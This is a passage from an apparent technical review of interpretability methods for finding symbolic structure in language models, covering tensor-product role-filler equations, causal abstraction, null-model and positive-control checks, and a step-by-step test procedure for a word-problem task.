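They tried five sets of roles. The table shows the role that each set gives the letter M in the list Q M Z C.

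| Roles | Role of M | Number of roles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | second | 6 | poor |
| Right to left | third from last | 6 | nearly as good as both directions |
| Both directions | second and third from last | 21 | at least 99.98% correct in every copy |
| Neighbours | between Q and Z | 729 | worse than both directions |
| No positions | present | 1 | poor |

Counting positions from the end suits this task because the reversed list starts with the last letter. The equation without positions does poorly, which confirms that the network stores order. The equation with neighbour roles does worse than the one with two-way roles despite having far more adjustable parameters, so flexibility alone does not produce a good result.

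McCoy and colleagues repeated this with three other architectures and two other tasks that depend on order. With two-way roles, average accuracy was at least 97.3 per cent in every case. They also trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order doesn't matter. The equation without positions worked fairly well for those networks.

The method can also fail. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) used an earlier version of it in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* and found no set of roles that fitted a network reading lists in both directions. For four models that encoded sentences, an equation without positions was about as good as the others on most tests.

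### Sentences in seven language models

A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, so it has no single vector for a sentence. McCoy and colleagues took the sentence's representation from the full stop, because it is the first token at which the model has processed the whole sentence. They studied seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b.

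They first trained a separate network to write out the preceding text from the vector at the full stop. The network got every word right for all sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", usually for more than 85 per cent of lists of three to five nouns, and usually for more than 50 per cent of sentences with more complex grammar.

They then gave this network the equation's output in place of the real vectors. On the simple sentences, with roles for subject, verb and object, it was still always right. On the lists, with two-way roles, it did about as well as with the real vectors. On the complex sentences, roles based on grammar did worse than roles based only on a word's position counted from each end, so the vector at the full stop seems to store mostly word order.

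On the complex sentences, the network was often more accurate with the equation's vectors than with the model's real ones. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, accuracy rose from 71 to 96 per cent. McCoy and colleagues think the real vectors follow the equation imperfectly and the equation removes the noise. That may be right, but the equation's input is the correct list of words and positions, so it can also restore a word that the model's own vector has lost. The result shows that the network can use vectors in the equation's format, but not that the model's own vectors contain the full sentence.

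These experiments also don't show that a language model uses the structure, because a new network, trained for the purpose, read the vectors.

### Arithmetic, logic, code and grammar in GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS and let the model itself produce the answer. They used six tasks:

- sums such as 7 + −6 × 3, with numbers from −9 to 9;
- syllogisms, in which the model picks the first of four conclusions that follows from two premises;
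- short Python programs that define two functions and two lists of letters, then apply one of the functions to one of the lists;
- three grammar tasks, which are to make a sentence passive, put it into the present tense or turn it into a question.

The roles that worked best were specific to each task, such as "second letter of list x" or "adjective describing the object". In this scheme, each token's vector contains the token itself and every token before it, so the vector at "poet" in "The spy helped the poet" contains five fillers. Each role combines the filler's own position with the position of the vector that stores it. In this vector, "spy" has the role "subject noun, stored at the object noun".

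They replaced the vectors for the whole question in all 25 layers, leaving only the instructions and solved examples unchanged. GPT-OSS then did almost as well as before, and the largest fall in average accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Equations that built each token's vector from that token alone did worse, so the model's vectors seem to combine information from several tokens.

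The measure counts right answers, so it doesn't show whether the model makes the same mistakes after the replacement. This matters little for tasks where GPT-OSS is nearly always right. But it got only 76 per cent of the syllogisms right, and with an equation in place it could get the same score while failing on different ones.

### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

If a vector is a sum of separate filler-role pairs, an experimenter can edit one pair and leave the rest alone. Take "The clever doctor helped the lawyer". The edit subtracts the equation's vector for "clever" as the subject's adjective and adds its vector for "clever" as the object's adjective:

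$$E' = E - W(\text{clever} \otimes \text{subject adjective}) + W(\text{clever} \otimes \text{object adjective})$$

If the task is to make the sentence passive, the model should now write "The clever lawyer was helped by the doctor". In GPT-OSS, the experimenters have to make a version of this edit at every token and layer where the equation predicts a trace of "clever".

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit in GPT-OSS, and on average 90.3 per cent of the edits had the intended effect. Moving an adjective in the present-tense task worked 98 per cent of the time, and swapping two numbers in a sum 97.8 per cent. Moving a clause such as "who helped the astronauts" sometimes also required a verb to change from singular to plural, and the model usually made that change.

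Editing only the affected token worked almost as well when the edit replaced one word with another, but accuracy dropped substantially when the edit moved a word to another position. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mainly at the word itself and to spread information about structure over many tokens.

These edits might only change a word's place in the line. To test this, McCoy and colleagues used pairs such as these:

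- In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", move "popular" to the librarian.
- In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", also move "popular" to the librarian.

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but they make different grammatical changes. If only the place mattered, an edit made for one sentence would also work in the other. For sentences like these, the mismatched edit worked at most 7 per cent of the time, while the matching edit worked at least 94 per cent of the time. For sentences with "who" clauses, the mismatched edit worked up to 61 per cent of the time, so word order probably matters more there.

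An equation can support such edits even if it leaves out much of what a vector contains. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted the same kind of equation to simple sentences in three language models. It accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the vectors, which may leave a good deal unexplained. But the effects of activation patches built from the equation matched those of ordinary patches almost perfectly. They could also derive working probes from the equation, because a linear probe for the subject does much the same thing as unbinding the subject.

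### Pairs left out of the fitting

A good fit doesn't show that a model combines fillers with roles, because training can give an equation with enough dimensions a separate code for every pair, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted the equation again with some pairs left out.

For the letter lists, one of these pairs was C in third place. The fitting data still included C in other places and other letters in third place. The equation can predict the code for C in third place if the network builds it from a code for C and a code for third place, and uses both codes in other pairs. It can't if every pair has its own arbitrary code, because the other pairs then contain no information about this one.

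For comparison, they calculated the best score possible without systematic codes. A guesser that placed all the familiar letters correctly would still have to put the n remaining letters into n empty places at random. It would get them all right with probability 1/n!, or 50 per cent for two letters and about 4 per cent for four.

They also built two networks whose codes they knew. One combined fillers with roles, and the other had a random code for every filler-role pair. The equation fitted both networks well when no pairs were left out, but when some were, it succeeded on the first and failed completely on the second. Fitting the equation therefore shows whether a code is systematic only if some pairs are left out.

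The equation beat the comparison score for all seven language models, except in some first-layer cases, and for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. Success often depended on a penalty for using many dimensions. In preliminary runs on three of the models, accuracy with five new pairs was zero without the penalty and 86 to 90 per cent with it. The penalty seems fair because it makes it harder for the equation to become a table of pairs.

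Arithmetic was the exception. In the runs used to choose the penalty, its best accuracy with two new pairs was 43 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while the other five tasks scored 94 per cent or more. The experimenters left out three digits for each place in the sum, so the remaining digits may have been too few to learn from. GPT-OSS may also encode a number differently depending on where it appears. Either way, the experiment doesn't provide this evidence of systematic codes for arithmetic, the task that most resembles the glorp question.

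### Who chooses the roles

McCoy and colleagues choose the roles themselves, and the roles can contain a lot of information. In arithmetic, a number's role includes whether it is negative and which operators came before it. The researchers' own program works this out and supplies it to the equation, so the program has already done part of the analysis.

They reply that most choices of roles could fail, as left-to-right roles did for reversal, and that more roles don't guarantee a better fit. In the syllogism task, 1,772 task-specific roles did better than 1,956 two-way roles. They also say they fixed the roles on purpose, because they wanted to study how a model stores information, not which information it stores. In a 2020 study, Soulos and colleagues let the method find its own roles.

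They accept that a successful equation may contain more than the model does. Two-way roles would perfectly fit a network that counts only from the left, because the equation can ignore the count from the right. A good fit therefore shows that a set of roles works, but not that the model uses exactly those roles.

The equation also doesn't distinguish tensor products from rival ways of combining vectors, such as holographic reduced representations, multiply-add-permute and binary spatter codes. McCoy and colleagues note that all of these are special cases of their equation. A holographic representation, for example, adds certain entries of the grid together to keep the result small. For "cats chase dogs", it adds 4 to 1 and −2 to 3, which gives (5, 1), while "dogs chase cats" gives (3, 5). W can perform these additions, so the equation would fit either kind of model. McCoy and colleagues accept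 this because their claim is about what these methods share, which is multiplying fillers by roles and adding the results.

### Structured codes and symbolic operations

Many symbolic operations need a structured representation. A system can't swap the subject and object of a sentence if it hasn't stored which is which. But Fodor and Pylyshyn also required that the system's operations depend on that structure, and very different operations can work on the same code. One system could find the subject of "cats chase dogs" by unbinding. Another could compare the code with a long list of stored sentences and report the subject listed with the nearest match. The equation would fit both systems equally well. Changing "cats" to "birds" in the code would also change both systems' answers, as long as "birds chase dogs" was on the list.

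McCoy and colleagues say they study the structure of representations and leave open how networks produce this structure and how later layers process it. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes a complete feather without explaining how it grows.

Their arithmetic experiment leaves open how GPT-OSS multiplies. The equation adds up a separate contribution from each filler, so no term depends on the sizes of two numbers at once. It can represent both −6 and 3, but can at best roughly approximate their product. Since the experimenters replaced the question's vectors in every layer and the model still usually answered correctly, GPT-OSS probably multiplies later, at the tokens where it writes the answer. The equation therefore describes the numbers that go into the multiplication, which GPT-OSS could do with a rule, a bag of heuristics or a memorised table.

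Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, studied a small transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The roles are the 64 squares, and the fillers are "empty", "mine" and "opponent's". The model has to work out the fillers from the moves, because the input never states who holds a square. A probe built on these roles and fillers read the board with 99 per cent accuracy, and changing a square in the model's state changed the moves it treated as legal in almost exactly the right way. However, Lee and colleagues tried many edit strengths for each test position, which makes success easier, and edits based on ordinary probes worked about as well. The experiment also doesn't show how the model updates the board after a move. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural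 Networks* comes closer to testing operations, because it compares small networks with complete algorithms, whose rules operate on typed variables that can change.

McCoy and colleagues argue that their results count against theories that do without symbols. They favour Smolensky's view that networks approximate symbol systems rather than implement them exactly, and cite the failed edits as evidence. But that evidence is ambiguous, because some edits would also fail on an exactly symbolic model if the researchers had chosen slightly wrong roles.

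They also discuss why networks with systematic codes often fail on new combinations. A network trained on sentences where "hedgehog" is only ever a subject often makes mistakes when it is an object. They suggest that training may produce systematic codes only for combinations that appear in the data. For example, word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, is a table with one vector per word, in which king − man + woman is close to queen. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, the table would have had no useful vector for it, even if the other entries were systematic.

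Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, raised a related objection to Smolensky's proposal. They argued that the ability to think "dogs chase cats" must follow from the ability to think "cats chase dogs", and that a network with tensor products doesn't guarantee this. DISCOVER shows only that tensor-product codes often develop in practice.

The test with missing pairs doesn't settle this, because McCoy and colleagues left the pairs out only when fitting the equation, not when training the models. A stricter test would train the list-reversing network on lists that never have C in third place, then give its decoder the equation's code for a list that does. The decoder should write C in the right place if it unbinds third place and writes whatever symbol is there, but it should fail if it relies on stored combinations.

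## Which controls the cases share and which they lack

McCoy and colleagues tested their method on two networks whose codes they already knew, and found that a good fit alone was not enough to distinguish them. Few of the other studies included such a check. Without one, it is hard to know how often a method wrongly detects or misses a symbolic step.

### Causal abstraction

Most experiments that edit a model's internal state are based on a theory called causal abstraction. In this theory, an algorithm describes a network if every change to a step of the algorithm has a matching change to the network's state, and both changes have the same effect on the answer. In practice, researchers test only changes that replace a value with the one from another real question.

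For questions of the form "What is k times the glorp of n?", one possible algorithm computes g = n + 1, then k × g. The experimenter takes two questions and replaces the first question's g with the second's, in both the algorithm and the network. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same answer. Here are four swaps with invented results.

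| First question | Second question | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the glorp of 7 | Three times the glorp of 4 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 10 |
| Three times the glorp of 4 | Twice the glorp of 7 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 24 |
| Twice the glorp of 1 | Five times the glorp of 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 |
| Five times the glorp of 2 | Twice the glorp of 8 | 5 × 9 = 45 | 15 |

The network's output matches the algorithm's in three of the four cases, an accuracy of 75 per cent. In the last case, the network's output did not change from its original answer.

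The experimenter also has to know where the network stores g, which seldom has its own neuron. Suppose a network stores g and k as the pair (g + k, g − k). For twice the glorp of 7, g is 8 and k is 2, so the pair is (10, 6). For three times the glorp of 4, the pair is (8, 2). In each pair, g is half the sum of the two numbers, not either number alone. To swap g, the experimenter converts both pairs back into g and k, replaces the 8 with the 5, and converts the result into a new pair, (7, 3). The conversion between a pair and its g and k is an alignment map.

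Researchers don't know the right map for a real model in advance, so they usually train one. Feucht and colleagues found their directions for months and offsets with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a map until the swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. The training therefore optimizes for the same result that researchers later count as evidence.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

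Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can make a perfect score meaningless. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- it is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with all finite texts;
- no layer loses information, so different inputs always lead to different internal states;
- at every layer, there is some state that would produce each possible answer;
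- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

If these hold and the map can be arbitrarily complex, every algorithm that solves the task describes the network perfectly. For the glorp questions, a second algorithm could compute k × n and then add k. This always gives the same answer as k × (n + 1) but never computes the glorp. With a suitable map for each, both algorithms would score 100 per cent on the same network.

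The reason is that every internal state identifies its input. A complex enough map can therefore do the calculation itself, in effect recovering both questions, computing the algorithm's answer after the swap, and producing a state that makes the network give that answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training would find such a map.

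Their experiments show that it often does. In one task, a small network receives four lists of numbers and must determine whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are either both true or both false. Guessing would be right about half the time. With the most complex map, the expected algorithm reached over 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights, in the best of five runs.

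The other task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end in "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate value, the order in which the names appear. It scored 100 per cent on Pythia language models with random weights, and it also fitted two small trained models that had never learned the task. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

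One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the model's vectors but can't do much calculation of their own. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect from the start.

However, a linear map can miss a value that the model uses. Suppose a network stores g in one direction when k is even and in another when k is odd. A map that depends on whether k is even or odd would find g every time, but a fixed rotation would not. A linear map can still pick out a whole plane, such as the one that holds one of Llama's circles. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps in the name task but say they can't formally justify the preference. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear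 maps may learn part of the task.

Testing a map on new data helps only if the data differ from the training data in a relevant way. The complex maps generally worked on questions they had not seen in training, but in the name task they failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. McCoy and colleagues' test with missing pairs supports the same conclusion.

The maps in the month study were linear, but they could still overfit. With offsets from 1 to 24, there are only 288 different month questions, while a map with eight directions in Llama has over 30,000 adjustable numbers. The transfer of totals between plain sums and month questions is therefore better evidence than the swaps within one task. The theorem doesn't affect experiments that copy a whole vector, because they need no trained map.

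### Null models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that studies of neural networks need a similar check. The proposal is to run the whole method again on null models, such as copies of the network with random weights, and count how many of them score at least as well as the real one. If there are B null models and m of them do, then

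$$p = \frac{1 + m}{1 + B}$$

In an invented example, a probe reads the glorp of a number from 1 to 10 with 62 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 10 per cent. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on 99 copies of the model with random weights, and six of them reach at least 62 per cent. Then p = (1 + 6)/(1 + 99) = 0.07, which is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The random copies' success isn't surprising, because a classifier can learn to answer "eight" from anything that preserves the seven.

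The test need not be expensive. With 20 null models the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just low enough.

*Dead Salmons* applies the test to BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes on every layer distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. According to the paper, the other layers may still contain this information. Much of it is already in the vectors for the individual words and survives a pass through random layers, so the test measures only what the trained layers add.

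A third experiment kept the word vectors of a small Pythia model and randomised the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places, and the output of the last random layer still explained about 38 per cent. The trained model's final layers explained clearly more. A researcher who compared those layers only with guessing would have credited them with all of the geographic information, including what was already in the word vectors.

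Each null model tests a different explanation. Random layers on top of trained word vectors show how much information the words alone provide. Shuffled labels show how much a probe can memorise. A half-trained network shows whether a finding depends on the network having learned the task.

Beating a null model is still only weak evidence for an account of a network, as *Dead Salmons* acknowledges, because several incompatible accounts may do so. Its example is a network that copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Switching off either one never changes the output, because the other still holds a copy of X. An experimenter who removes one part at a time would conclude that the network uses neither. Preferring the simplest account doesn't help, since "only A" and "only B" are equally simple. But when X is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output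 to 1, which shows that A matters, and the same test works for B.

Networks of neurons can also compensate for damage. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish between showing that a part affects behaviour and showing what the part does. To show what it does, an experimenter has to predict which results should change, how, and which should stay the same.

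### Positive controls

A method that finds no symbolic operation in a language model may be unable to detect one. To rule this out, researchers can test the method on a network known to contain the operation. One way to get such a network is to compile a program, which means turning it into a transformer's weights without any training.

One example is Weng and colleagues' parity network, whose program has three instructions: Select chooses which positions each position attends to, Aggregate combines the values there, and Zipmap applies a function at each position. The tool Tracr converts such programs into weights. Weng and colleagues also had a language model write 20 candidate programs for a task, then compiled them and kept the ones that got some examples right.

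Compiled networks have been used to help language models calculate, for example by correcting a wrong answer to 364425 − 216582 from 148843 to 147843. A compiled network that computes parity could also serve as a positive control. Given 1011, the network counts three ones and outputs 1 for "odd". Given 1100, it counts two and outputs 0. Copying the count from the run on 1100 into the run on 1011 should change the output from 1 to 0, and a patching method that can't do this is unlikely to work on Llama.

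Parity is a poor choice for this purpose, though, because copying the finished answer would also change the output to 0. A compiled network for "k times the glorp of n" would be better, since a successful swap can give an output that is not the answer to either question.

Compiled networks also keep each variable unusually separate from the others, so a method could pass a test on one and still fail on a trained model. Small trained networks are a harder test. Shalev Merin used five that needed a certain value to do their task. McCoy and colleagues used encoders with fixed random weights, because training might have given structure to a network meant to have none.

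### The nine cases compared

The table compares one main study from each case: Mirzadeh and colleagues on word problems, Thatikonda and colleagues on rewritten logic problems, Perrier on typed steps, Feucht and colleagues on months, Ye and colleagues on off-by-one addition, Yang and colleagues on ABA sequences, Wu and colleagues on variables in programs, Shalev Merin on unwritten middle values, and McCoy and colleagues on role-filler equations.

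"New symbols" means words or letters whose meaning or role depends only on the prompt. "New kinds of data" means a test on items unlike those used in training or fitting. A dash means that the main results include no such control, though the paper may have one in an appendix. "n/a" means that the study fitted nothing to a model's internal state.

| Case | New symbols | Answer-changing edits | Minimal pairs | Causal intervention | Null model | Positive control | New kinds of data |
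|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | – | yes | partly | – | – | – | n/a |
| Rewritten logic | – | yes | yes | – | – | – | n/a |
| Typed steps | – | – | – | – | – | – | n/a |
| Months | – | yes | – | yes | – | – | yes |
| Off-by-one addition | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| ABA sequences | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Variables in programs | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | – | partly |
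| Middle values | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Role-filler equations | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Six of the nine studies changed the model's internal state, but only two used both a null model and a positive control. Those two relied on artificial states and small purpose-built networks rather than copies of the language models with random weights. Wu and colleagues are rated "partly" for a null model because they also examined their network at earlier stages of training, when it couldn't yet do the task. They tested the network itself on unfamiliar programs, but didn't show that the directions they found for names and numbers would still work there. Shalev Merin tried the revised operation test on fresh problems but didn't move a value such as "France" into a different kind of question.

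Other studies of the same tasks supply some of the missing controls. Li and Webb's networks with full role-token bias work much like a null model for ABA sequences, since they could do the task without comparing tokens, and their flip rate was near zero. For arithmetic, De Leeuw and colleagues replaced the digits with words but looked only at the answers. Ye and colleagues looked inside the model, but with ordinary digits. An experiment that looked inside the model while using words for digits would be harder to pass by remembering sums.

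Tests that score only answers could use these controls too. A positive control for the word problems would be a simulated solver that always chooses the right formula but makes independent errors in 2 per cent of its sums. It would get about 92 per cent of four-sum problems right, and its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 such problems would typically be about 12 points apart. A spread of this size therefore can't show that a model lacks the rule.

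### A procedure for a new task

Suppose we want to know whether a model works out the price of one wug when it answers this question: "A dax costs 4 coins and a wug costs 3 coins more than a dax. Ann buys 5 wugs. How much does she pay?" The proposed algorithm adds 4 and 3 to get 7, then multiplies 7 by 5 to get 35.

For the swap, we need a second question that reaches its middle value in a different way. Suppose a dax costs 10 coins, a wug costs 2 coins less, and Ben buys 3 wugs. One wug then costs 8 coins, and Ben pays 24. If we copy part of the model's state from Ben's question into Ann's, we can infer from the new answer what the copied part probably contained.

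| What the copy contained | Ann's total |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the model uses | 35 |
| The price of one wug, 8 | 5 × 8 = 40 |
| The price of a dax, 10 | 5 × (10 + 3) = 65 |
| The difference in price, 2 | 5 × (4 + 2) = 30 |
| Both the 10 and the 2 | 5 × (10 + 2) = 60 |
| The number of wugs, 3 | 3 × 7 = 21 |
| Ben's total | 24 |

The procedure starts with the checks that take the least effort. It then follows Hu and colleagues' distinctions by testing whether the value is present, whether the model uses it, and what it does, in that order.

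1. Ask for each step separately: what does one wug cost, and what is 5 × 7? If the model gets either wrong, a wrong total doesn't show that it can't combine the steps.
2. Change the invented words and use some unusual prices, such as 4,318 coins. A model that had memorised small sums could otherwise seem to have a rule. When testing for significance, treat versions of one question as related.
3. Change "more" to "less", so that a wug costs 1 coin and Ann pays 5. Without this edit, a model that always added the first two numbers would seem to understand the comparison.
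4. Write down rival algorithms before looking inside. The model could work out 5 × 4 = 20 and 5 × 3 = 15 and add them, which gives 35 without the price of one wug. Plan at least one experiment for which the rivals predict different results, or the first algorithm that fits may look like the only one.
5. Compile one network for the proposed algorithm and one for the rival, and try the method on both. If it can't find the 7 in the first, then failing to find it in the language model doesn't show that it is absent. If it also finds a 7 in the second, then finding one in the language model doesn't show that the model computed it.
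6. Look for the 7 with a probe, and repeat the search on copies of the model with random weights. A probe can work out 7 from separate traces of the 4 and the 3, which could make it seem that the model had added them.
7. Copy the state from Ben's question into Ann's. An answer of 35 suggests that the probe found a value the model doesn't use, at least at that place, and 24 suggests that the copy contained only the finished total. An answer of 40 is what the proposed algorithm predicts, but a copy of "2 less than 10" could also produce it. To rule that out, repeat the swap without the directions that represent the 10 and the 2.
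8. If switching off part of the model has no effect, also try giving it a new value. The model may have a second copy of the price, and the part would then seem unnecessary when it isn't.
9. If training chose the directions for the swap, use a linear map, test it on words and prices that it wasn't trained on, and run the same search on the random copies. This guards against a map that does the calculation itself.
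10. Copy the 8 into a different kind of question, such as whether Ann can buy one wug with 7 coins. The answer should change from yes to no. If it doesn't, the model may have a step that works only for totals, which the earlier checks could mistake for a general one.
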